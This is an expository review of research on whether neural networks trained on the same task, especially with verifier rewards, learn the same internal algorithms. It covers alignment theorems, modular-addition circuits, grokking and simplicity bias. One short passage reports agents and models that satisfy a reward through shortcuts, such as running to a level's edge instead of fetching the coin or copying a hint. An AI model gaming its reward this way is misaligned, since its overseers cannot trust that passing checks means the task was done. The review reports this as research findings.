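The proof relies on kinks, the points where a rectified linear unit's output changes slope as its value crosses zero. If the next layer reads the unit, that layer's values have kinks there too. A linear map that loses no information can't remove or create a kink, so if the next layers of the two networks are weakly aligned, they must have kinks at the same inputs. In the adding example, the original's units have kinks where x = 0 and where y = 0, while the altered version's have them where x + y = 0 and where y = 0, so the next layers could not be weakly aligned if they read all these units. When the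 kinks coincide, the units match, because two linear functions that are zero at exactly the same points are multiples of each other.

The theorem derives a stricter kind of similarity from weak alignment. It doesn't explain why two networks should be weakly aligned, and nobody has calculated m for a realistic task. Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version, in which the guaranteed fraction falls with the square of the errors in weak alignment.

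### Working backwards from the output

Their second main theorem extends alignment from the final layer to the earlier ones. Suppose two networks of the same depth are weakly aligned at their final layer, and every earlier layer is minimal, meaning roughly that no unit is idle, duplicates another or cancels out against others. Then the units match at every earlier layer, for all but a negligible set of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, after a pattern that Thobani and colleagues found in image-recognition networks, where the activity of separately trained networks diverged after each nonlinear step and came back together after the next linear one.

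The proof writes the shared final values as two sums, one for each network:

b + Σ vⱼ φ(gⱼ(x)) = b̃ + Σ ṽᵢ φ(g̃ᵢ(x))

Here φ is the nonlinearity, gⱼ(x) is the value that unit j receives for input x, vⱼ contains the unit's outgoing weights, and b is a constant. Symbols with tildes refer to the other network. If neither sum has redundant terms, the two sums can normally be equal for every x only if they contain the same terms. Matching the terms pairs the two networks' units one layer back, and the argument repeats from there.

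The argument could fail if the networks contain blocks of layers that have no overall effect. For rectified linear units, φ(t) − φ(−t) = t, so two units can pass a value through unchanged. Someone could insert such a pair at different depths in the two networks without affecting their outputs. The minimality requirement excludes most of these cases, and Yamins and Nayebi prove that the rest have probability zero if the weights are drawn from an ordinary continuous distribution.

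Real networks match only approximately at the final layer. For minimal networks with a small enough final mismatch, and under a further condition that Yamins and Nayebi prove almost all weights satisfy, the fraction of matching units at an earlier layer is at least

1 − e²(L₁L₂ ⋯ Lₖ)² / ((1 − θ)²d)

where e is the mismatch at the final layer, k is the number of layers between the two, θ is the accuracy required for a match, and each L limits how much a mismatch can grow from one layer to the layer before it. Take e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, d = 1,000 and L = 2 throughout. The formula then guarantees matches for 74% of the units four layers back, but five layers back it guarantees nothing. These values are only illustrative, since Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate L for any real architecture. They do show how quickly the guarantee can weaken with depth.

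Most language models are transformers, which pass information along a residual stream, a vector that each block reads and adds to. Yamins and Nayebi find that weak alignment spreads backwards through this stream, but the stream's individual coordinates don't have to match. Strong alignment applies inside the blocks, to the hidden units of the feed-forward parts and to whole attention heads, though the internals of each head can vary somewhat. Comparing two transformers coordinate by coordinate in the residual stream could therefore miss a match that exists elsewhere.

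Zippering requires much more information than a verifier provides. A language model's final layer gives every possible token a score, and the theorem requires a linear correspondence between two models' scores on every input. Suppose the task is to report whether a number x is positive. One network's final value is x, while the other's is x for negative numbers and 2x for positive ones. An answer matcher that checks only the sign accepts both networks for every x, but no linear map converts one value into the other, because only the second changes slope at zero. Two models can therefore pass the verifier on every input without meeting the theorem's main condition.

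A penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in *Tulu 3*, changes this in principle. With the usual KL penalty, the objective has a single best output distribution for each prompt, which is the starting model's own with the probability of every accepted output raised by the same factor relative to the rejected ones. Two models that reached this optimum from the same start would have identical output distributions. But the verifier would have determined only which outputs were accepted, and everything else would have come from the starting model.

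### Are trained networks minimal?

An accept-or-reject reward does not favour minimal networks. The modulo-4 counter would receive the same reward as the two-state machine, and a network with duplicate units can receive the same reward as one without them. Even AlphaProof's penalty for long proofs did not penalise the size or redundancy of the network that produced them. Any pressure toward minimality must come from something else, such as a limit on the network's size or a penalty on large weights.

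Yamins and Nayebi argue that trained networks may still be close enough to minimal. The theorems compare the budget m with the number of units in one layer, not with the total number of weights, so the fact that modern networks have far more weights than they seem to need doesn't show that most of their parts are redundant. Some image models have 768-dimensional embeddings and feed-forward layers of 3,072 units, which isn't many for the range of visual features they have to represent. Language models also keep improving at predicting text as developers make them larger and train them on more data, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that m/d is "often not tiny" and may be moderate or high.

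This makes extensive redundancy less likely, but it doesn't establish that m is large. The budget counts only the units that every solution must use, and a trained network may use many more. For example, it might use 900 units in a layer when other weights could solve the task with 300. The evidence from larger models also concerns text prediction, where the loss can keep falling as the predicted probabilities improve. A verifier's reward can't rise further once it accepts every output on the training problems, and fairly few units may be enough to reach that point.

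The exceptions to zippering have probability zero for randomly chosen weights, but training doesn't choose weights at random. For example, some penalties push many weights to exactly zero, which would almost never happen by chance. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why training should favour the exceptions, but acknowledge that this assumption and the assumption of minimality still need testing. To estimate how many units a task requires, they suggest narrowing a layer, removing units from a trained network, or retraining the network with fewer units.

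## Small networks that learn the same task in different ways

The theorems describe networks that could exist, but experiments can show which ones training produces. This is easiest with small networks and simple tasks, because researchers can check every answer and examine all the internal activity. Most of the experiments below gave the networks the correct output for each training input, which is more informative than a verifier's accept or reject. But an answer matcher would still give full reward to any network that answers every input correctly, whichever algorithm it uses.

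### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, a task with only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. They describe two algorithms that the networks seemed to use: the Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had already found, and the Pizza, which was new.

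Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. The network stores a number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle between successive numbers. Modulo 12, with w = 30°, 10 sits at 300°, the point (0.50, −0.87), and 3 sits at 90°, the point (0, 1).

The Clock then adds the two angles, which it can do by multiplying coordinates:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb = 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

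sin(wa + wb) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50

The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30°, the position of the number 1. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and 0.87 for its neighbours, 0 and 2.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, which corresponds to the answer 1. The numbers 5 and 8 also add to 1, and their midpoint is at 195°, on the other side of the centre. Doubling that gives 390°, which is 30° again. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices like a pizza.

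A network can double the angle with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, since rectified linear units easily produce absolute values. The Clock algorithm has to multiply its two inputs, which a transformer can do with its attention heads.

The Pizza's score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 10 and 3 it is 0.26, so the correct answer scores 0.26 and its neighbours 0.22. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, it is zero, so all the candidates tie. Networks compensate for this by using several circles with different frequencies (values of w), so that numbers far apart on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

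The extra factor also makes the two algorithms distinguishable. With only one circle left in the same network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who reads the scores of all 59 candidates can therefore see a difference that an answer matcher would miss, because the matcher receives only the top-scoring answer.

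### What tips a network toward the Clock or the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues varied how much a network's attention could depend on its input. A setting α, the attention rate, blends the network's own attention weights M with a constant pattern J:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

When the attention rate α is 0, attention treats every input alike, and when it is 1, attention works normally. Networks with a low attention rate mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with a high rate mostly learned the Clock. In wider networks, the change from Pizza to Clock came at a higher rate. The researchers think this is because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

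Every network in this comparison answered all the held-out questions correctly. Changing the architecture while keeping the task the same changed the apparent algorithm, which suggests that the task alone didn't determine the algorithm.

This comparison leaves out most of the trained networks. Only 34% of the single-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves their algorithms for future work.

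### One algorithm or several

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that all these networks follow the same general plan. They build on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 10 + 3 modulo 12 from two remainders. Dividing the sum by 3 leaves 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing it by 4 also leaves 1, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. Only 1 is on both lists, so the answer is 1. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder.

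Because 59 is prime, it has no such factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers close together on one of the circles, with each neuron responding to one group. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle may be far apart on another, so combining a few circles identifies the answer.

A theorem in the paper estimates how many circles this takes. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random for addition modulo n. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other by more than a fraction δ of the highest possible score if

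m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough modulo 59 and nine modulo 5,900. This number grows only with the logarithm of n, as does the number of factors the exact theorem can use.

The researchers tested this account on ordinary feed-forward networks and on both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers. Many networks kept their accuracy when the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with fitted sums of sine waves. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n. Training modulo 66, a composite number, favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

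A feed-forward network with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings doesn't fit the logarithmic pattern. It learns about n/2 frequencies, which is 29 when the modulus n is 59. Adding embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

They compare their general plan to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures, so the Clock and the Pizza could share the plan and still differ in their details. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that training doesn't naturally produce the Clock at all. They examined hundreds of their own networks and two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. In both published networks, the values entering the neurons of a given frequency formed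 the Pizza's disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variation. Zhong and colleagues found that the output scores depended much less on the distance between a and b in their Clock network than in their Pizza network, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report some dependence in both types.

They did find a different shape in feed-forward networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. These networks keep a separate position for each number, which takes four dimensions and forms a torus, the surface of a ring. A linear map can turn the torus into the disc by adding the positions, but no linear map can reverse this. The two representations would therefore not be aligned even in the weak sense that Yamins and Nayebi define.

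Whether the networks count as the same depends on what we compare:

| Level | Comparison between networks |
|---|---|
| Answers | the same for all 3,481 questions |
| General plan | the same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Combining a and b | two methods according to Zhong and colleagues, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute this |
| First-layer representation | a disc or a torus, depending on how the inputs enter |
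| Number of frequencies | a handful or about n/2, depending on the architecture |

The general plan appears in several architectures, so the task may explain it. But all the networks were trained by gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, which could also have favoured the plan.

### Shuffles as matrices or as cosets

Modular addition is one example of group multiplication, in which two operations combine into a third from the same set. Another example is combining the six possible rearrangements of three cards, since doing one after another always has the same effect as one of the six. A network can learn to identify that single rearrangement when given the two that were combined.

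Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that networks combine group operations using representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices combines the operations. They saw this as a generalisation of the Clock algorithm. Stander and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and concluded that they used cosets. McCracken and colleagues present Stander's work as a refutation of Chughtai's claim, but they have an interest in the outcome because their own theory generalises the coset account.

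A coset method for three cards could start by tracking the top card. If the first rearrangement moves the top card to the middle and the second moves the middle card to the bottom, the combination moves the top card to the bottom. Two of the six rearrangements do that, and they form a coset. Tracking the middle card in the same way leaves only one possible answer.

The two descriptions overlap. One way to represent each rearrangement is a matrix of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row 3, column 1 if the top card moves to the bottom. That entry is 1 for exactly the two rearrangements in the coset above, so a neuron that tracks it fits both descriptions. Other matrix representations don't correspond to cosets as directly, so evidence about them could distinguish the two descriptions. Since both teams used the same training conditions, their disagreement is more likely to be about how to interpret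 the networks than about what training produced.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group. They tested modular addition themselves and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations, but did not examine the groups in between.

### Tracking a long sequence of shuffles

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a longer version of this task in language models. They trained models to report the order of three or five objects after each shuffle in a sequence of 100. Nearly all the models learned one of two algorithms.

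The associative algorithm combines neighbouring shuffles before computing the order of the objects. Each position in the sequence holds the combined effect of the last two shuffles after the first layer, the last four after the second, and the last eight after the third, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles.

The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the whole sequence amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. This parity rules out half the possible orders, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. The model then finds the correct order by combining shuffles, much as the associative algorithm does.

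The researchers told the two apart with activation patching, the copying of activity between runs that He and colleagues used on their parity networks:

1. Take a sequence and change its first shuffle so that the final order is different.
2. Run the model on both sequences and record its activity on the original.
3. Run it on the changed sequence again, but at one layer replace the activity at the first few positions with the recorded activity.
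4. See whether the model now gives the original answer.

In the associative algorithm with eight shuffles, the effect of the first shuffle reaches position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. To restore the original answer, the researchers must therefore copy at least two, four or eight positions, depending on the layer.

In the parity-associative algorithm, the last position holds the parity after a few early layers. If the changed shuffle altered the parity, copying the first half of the sequence at a middle layer restores the rest of the answer but not the parity. The model then outputs an order with the wrong parity, as some of the trained models did.

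A second test gave the same classification. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the parity from a model's activity. The probes succeeded from early layers onward in parity-associative models, but only at the last layer or not at all in associative models. The researchers caution that a model using the algorithm must show these patterns, but that the patterns don't prove a model uses it.

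They found no model that applied the shuffles one at a time. They also found none that solved the whole task in a fixed number of layers, although a transformer could in principle do this for three objects, and checking only the answers would not have ruled it out.

The algorithm a model learns also affects its behaviour outside the training range. Both types were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then quickly became worse, but associative models generally did better on longer sequences. Parity-associative models often still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong. A verifier that tests only sequences of up to 100 shuffles would accept both types, but someone who later uses the model on longer sequences might notice the difference.

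Architecture and starting weights have the most influence on which algorithm a model learns, while the model's size has little effect. Training runs that differ only in the order of the data can also produce different algorithms. The table summarises the results for two families of language models.

| Training before the shuffle task | GPT-2 models | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| None | about half learn each algorithm | mostly parity-associative |
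| Ordinary text | about half learn each algorithm | mostly associative |
| Predicting parity | parity-associative | parity-associative |
| Predicting the next shuffle in sequences with statistical patterns | associative | associative |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence that earlier training matters, because the researchers changed it deliberately. Even Pythia models that had already learned from ordinary text switched from the associative algorithm to the parity-associative one when they were trained to predict parity first. Training models to predict random shuffles instead, as a control, didn't change the proportions. RLVR also starts from a trained model, so earlier training could affect which algorithm the model learns there too.

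### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The picture shows the network's output for every input on the grid, so comparing two pictures compares the two networks' functions across the whole grid.

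One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose which ones to breed, with no fixed target. An evolutionary algorithm changed the underlying networks from one generation to the next. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with regular layers. They then built a second network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to match the colour of every pixel, which produced a skull that looks identical to the first.

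The researchers could also draw each hidden unit's activity as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and the same units help draw both sides of the skull. In the trained copy, the hidden images are an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output.

The researchers varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture, a test they call a weight sweep. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed one eye while leaving the rest of the skull mostly intact. In the trained copy, changing every weight they varied distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning.

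Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be one regularity, such as symmetry, and entangled because changing one feature also disturbs others. They hypothesise that ordinary training toward a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large language models.

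The matrix Q from the earlier section can make an orderly linear representation look disorderly without changing any output, so the copy might contain orderly features spread across many units. The researchers looked for such features by combining units in other ways, and also moved all the weights at once in random directions. The copy still appeared disorganised, while the Picbreeder network still produced meaningful variations.

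The experiments show that networks can produce the same picture with different internal organisation. They are weaker evidence of how common fractured representations are. Kumar and colleagues analyse only three pictures in depth and judge by eye which changes are meaningful. Picbreeder's visitors also chose images over many generations, which favoured networks whose small changes produced interesting variations, while the copy wasn't selected in this way. As evidence from language models, the paper reports that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 is an old model, and the error alone doesn't show how it represented addition.

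Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference affects later learning. One example used the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetric V. They built networks by hand in which one weight controls the slope on both sides, and trained others from scratch to fit the same V. They then trained each network on positive x only, repeatedly switching between a slightly different slope and the original. In the hand-built networks, the slope on the negative side changed and returned along with the slope on the positive side, so these networks forgot much less than those trained from scratch. This advantage can disappear if the change in slope is too large. Networks with identical outputs can therefore respond differently to the same further training, and a verifier that checks only outputs cannot detect this in advance.

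### Recurrent networks and harder tasks

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries its hidden activity forward. Researchers can compare such networks by their weights or by their dynamics (how their activity changes over time). *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes sets of 400 networks that learned to reproduce a time interval. The networks fell into several solution types. A network's activity on the training inputs partly predicted its type, including how it would behave on other inputs.

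The variation needn't affect every part of a network. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task with the same objective developed several internal structures. In most runs, however, the units that generated one slow rhythm stayed relatively independent of the rest.

According to the contravariance principle, harder tasks should reduce this variety. But a harder task could make networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike, because many sets of weights produce the same dynamics. Suppose a network has ten hidden units. A solution that needs two of them can be arranged in 10 × 9 = 90 ways, and one that needs eight can be arranged in 1,814,400 ways. If a hard task allows only the second solution, all the networks that solve it have the same dynamics once we relabel their units, but their weights are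 less likely to match position by position. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies how to measure and control such variation.

### Many explanations of one network

All these comparisons depend on how researchers work out what a network is doing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether standard methods give a unique explanation even for one fixed network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation.

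There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is "A or B, but not both A and B". Another is "A without B, or B without A". These formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps, so they are different algorithms.

The team tested two common approaches to finding the algorithm:

- **Circuit first.** Researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when they remove everything else, and then interpret its units as logical operations. The team found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. On average, each had about 536 interpretations that fitted its activity, which makes more than 45,000 explanations.
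- **Algorithm first.** Researchers start with a formula and look for units that match its intermediate steps. When they change the activity of those units, the output must change as the formula predicts. The team tried only two formulas, and both passed this test perfectly. Together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the other. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

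Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. This resembles the contravariance argument, because each additional task constrains the network further. But the team counted explanations of each network, not differences between networks, so the result doesn't show that the networks became more alike.

These numbers partly reflect how permissive the criteria are. A circuit can perform the task after researchers delete the rest of the network, but the intact network may not rely on that circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify any parts it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough to identify a single one. Researchers who only want to predict or control what the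 network does may not need a unique explanation.

The experiments used tiny networks, and nobody can list every explanation of a large one. But when the researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so the problem doesn't disappear as soon as networks grow.

Some of the disagreement over the Clock and the Pizza, or over matrices and cosets, could have the same source. Two teams can examine similar networks with different methods and each find an explanation that passes its own tests. The state-tracking results are less open to this doubt because Li and colleagues applied the same patching test to every model and found two distinct patterns. Models with different patterns also tended to fail differently on long sequences. Those models do differ in some way, even if neither proposed algorithm describes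 them exactly.

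## Experiments on simplicity and other inductive biases

Several things could lead training to one fully rewarded solution instead of another:

- the architecture, because some functions correspond to many more settings of the weights than others
- gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce a measure of error called the loss
- weight decay, a penalty on large weights
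- the initial weights, both their overall size and their random values
- the order in which a network learns features, since a feature that already gives the right answers leaves little error for a second one to correct

In ordinary training they all act together, so researchers try to remove or change one at a time.

### Random weights favour simple functions

Researchers can measure the architecture's contribution without training, by choosing weights at random and recording which function the network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a small network with seven input bits and one output bit. Seven bits allow 2⁷ = 128 inputs, so a list of 128 zeros and ones describes the whole function. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can produce almost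 all of them.

Among ten billion random networks, some of these functions appeared many times. If all the functions were equally likely, almost certainly no two networks would have computed the same one. The frequencies fit a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely, although most of that range is extrapolated.

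The common functions were simple, in the sense that a compression method could shorten their lists a great deal. A list of 128 zeros compresses to almost nothing, while a typical random list hardly compresses at all. The researchers compared the frequencies with a general bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) is the approximate length in bits of f's shortest description. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, increasing K(f) by 20 bits lowers the bound on P(f) by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

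The formula gives only an upper bound, so complicated functions must be rare, but simple ones can be rare too. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't prove that networks are biased, only that any bias must satisfy the formula. The evidence for a strong bias therefore comes from the experiments.

The bound also applies to functions, not algorithms. The loop and the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n compute the same function, so they have the same K. Simplicity in this sense can help explain which outputs a network gives on inputs that the verifier never checked, but not which steps it takes to produce them.

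### Weakening the bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks perform well because of their bias toward simple functions. They varied the strength of this bias using networks with tanh units, where larger random initial weights make it weaker.

The researchers trained these networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions give the right answers on the 64 training inputs, so a verifier that checked only those inputs would accept any of these functions. A function picked at random from this set does no better than chance on the other inputs. When the target function was simple, networks with a strong simplicity bias did much better than chance, and networks with a weaker bias made significantly more errors. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

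The weaker bias fails because there are so many complicated functions. Each additional bit of description roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, the two effects cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. In the network with the weakest bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but the network still mostly produced complicated ones.

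Mingard and colleagues then predicted how complex the functions found by training would be. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by the chance that a function at that level fits the training data. The predictions closely matched the functions that gradient descent reached. In this small system, gradient descent behaved much like a random draw from all the weights that fit the data. The researchers don't claim this explains everything about larger models, and they suggest that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

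### Random search in place of gradient descent

A more direct way to test the optimiser's role is to train without gradient descent. "Guess and check" draws random sets of weights until one classifies every training example correctly. Like a verifier that checks only outputs, it uses only whether each set passes or fails. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, found that with small training sets this method was about as accurate on new examples as gradient descent. They concluded that good performance on new data doesn't depend on special properties of gradient descent.

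In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced part of this result to the initial weights. They used each method to train 2,000 networks to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 training images. All the networks classified these images perfectly.

| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, initial weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
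| Gradient descent, standard initial weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had used the larger initial weights in the second row. These produce very confident answers, so the loss is tiny once the answers are right, and training almost stops. With standard initial weights, training continues and moves the boundary between the two classes further from the training images.

Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks found by guess and check. These networks already had perfect training accuracy, but further training improved nearly all of them on new images. Gradient descent therefore moved the networks between solutions that an answer matcher would score equally on the training images. It could do this because the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers. RLVR may have less of this effect, since a question provides no training signal once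 the verifier accepts every sampled output.

The optimiser's importance also depends on the network's shape. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network helped gradient descent but not guess and check, which suggests the benefit came from the optimiser. Adding layers made guess and check worse and gradient descent either worse or no better, so they attributed that effect to the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved related results for networks that reconstruct a matrix from incomplete measurements. As width increases, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. As depth increases in a linear network with suitably scaled weights, guess and check becomes perfect, the opposite of the trend Peleg and Hein saw. Gradient descent did well throughout the accompanying experiments.

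All this evidence comes from small problems, because guess and check quickly becomes impractical. Random guessing labels 16 binary examples correctly about once in 65,536 attempts, and each further example doubles the number of attempts needed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the search may need only a few attempts when the target function is simple, because random weights produce simple functions comparatively often. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the search by estimating the volume of weight space around a trained network that gives similar behaviour. This volume was smaller for networks that did badly on new data, so random weights would be less likely to produce them.

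Random search becomes practical again if it starts from a pretrained language model. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola add random noise to all of a model's weights, repeat this many times, and take a majority vote among the altered models that score best on the training problems. With the same amount of computation, this was competitive with standard reinforcement learning methods, including Group Relative Policy Optimization. Useful changes were also more common near the weights of models with more pretraining. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 altered models at each noise level and found no improved versions of some models. When the search works, the starting weights seem to matter more than the search method.

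### Grokking and the cost of memorising

Weight decay can change a network's algorithm long after its training answers are all correct. In 2021, Power and colleagues described networks that first memorised their training examples and failed on new ones, then began to answer the new ones correctly much later in the same training run. This delayed change is known as grokking. An answer matcher that checked only the training examples would give full marks before, during and after it.

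Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch as a competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms. One memorises the examples and the other computes the answer in a general way. Training minimises

loss = prediction error + α × ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the weight decay. The prediction error falls as the network gives higher scores to the correct answers, which usually requires larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights down. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Once both circuits exist, training can reduce the loss by strengthening the efficient one and weakening the other.

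Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the memorising circuit has to store more. Suppose it needs 2 units of squared weight per example, and the general circuit needs 100 units for any number of examples. With 30 examples, the memorising circuit needs less, at 60 units, but with 1,000 examples it needs 2,000. The two circuits need the same amount at 50 examples, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size.

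The delay arises separately, because networks learn the general circuit more slowly. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables, so training could change only how strongly each contributed. When the general table was efficient but slow to learn, the simulation reproduced grokking. When the general table was made less efficient, it never took over, and when both tables were learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

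The researchers also used the theory to make predictions, which they confirmed in real networks. They predicted that a network that has already grokked should return to memorising if it then trains on fewer examples than the critical number, which they call ungrokking. They also found that a network trained on close to the critical number of examples improved late in training but reached only 83% accuracy on new examples. These results support the explanation better than the original observation does, because the researchers predicted them before looking for them.

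Weight decay can affect representations too. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained a small network to add modulo 17, using 100 random starts at each of several weight-decay settings. As weight decay increased, the number of runs that arranged the numbers in a circle, as the Pizza algorithm does, rose from 0 to 1, then 12, then 18. Most of the others formed grids, often with flaws. Runs with the same setting could end in either arrangement, so the random start also mattered. The solutions weren't equally good, though, and average accuracy on held-out sums ranged from 18% to 77% across the groups.

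In these examples, the general circuit needs the smallest weights, so weight decay looks like a preference for simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the two are closely connected, and describes minimising the size of the weights as a very strong bias toward functions that a short program can compute. But ungrokking shows that weight decay favours the lookup table over a short general rule when there are few enough training examples.

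### When the simple solution is wrong

A bias toward simplicity helps only if the intended solution is simple compared with the alternatives. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the function that networks with a strong simplicity bias learned most often was typically simpler than the target. It was correct on all the training inputs but made mistakes on the other inputs.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of a video-game level. Running right earned the same reward as looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the edge. The hint in Moya and colleagues' digit task was also a shortcut, because a model could satisfy the verifier by copying the hint without using the replacement rules.

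*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) cites a study which found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to rely on texture. Making them rely more on shape improved their accuracy and robustness. Either feature was enough to classify many of the training images, so the labels alone didn't determine which one the networks used.

The order in which a model learns patterns can make shortcuts more likely. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), transformers typically learn patterns that involve few parts of the input before patterns that combine many. A model might learn that one word in a question usually signals a certain answer before it learns how the whole sentence determines the answer. If the word is enough for every training question, the verifier accepts all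 the model's outputs, so its feedback doesn't push the model to learn the rest. Even one training question where the word suggests the wrong answer could change this.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language. A function that returns 1 for primes takes only a few characters to describe in a programming language with a built-in command for prime numbers, but in other languages the description must include a method of testing for them. By a standard theorem, the description lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the function. That constant may matter little for very long descriptions, but a difference of 20 bits changes the bound by a factor of about a million.

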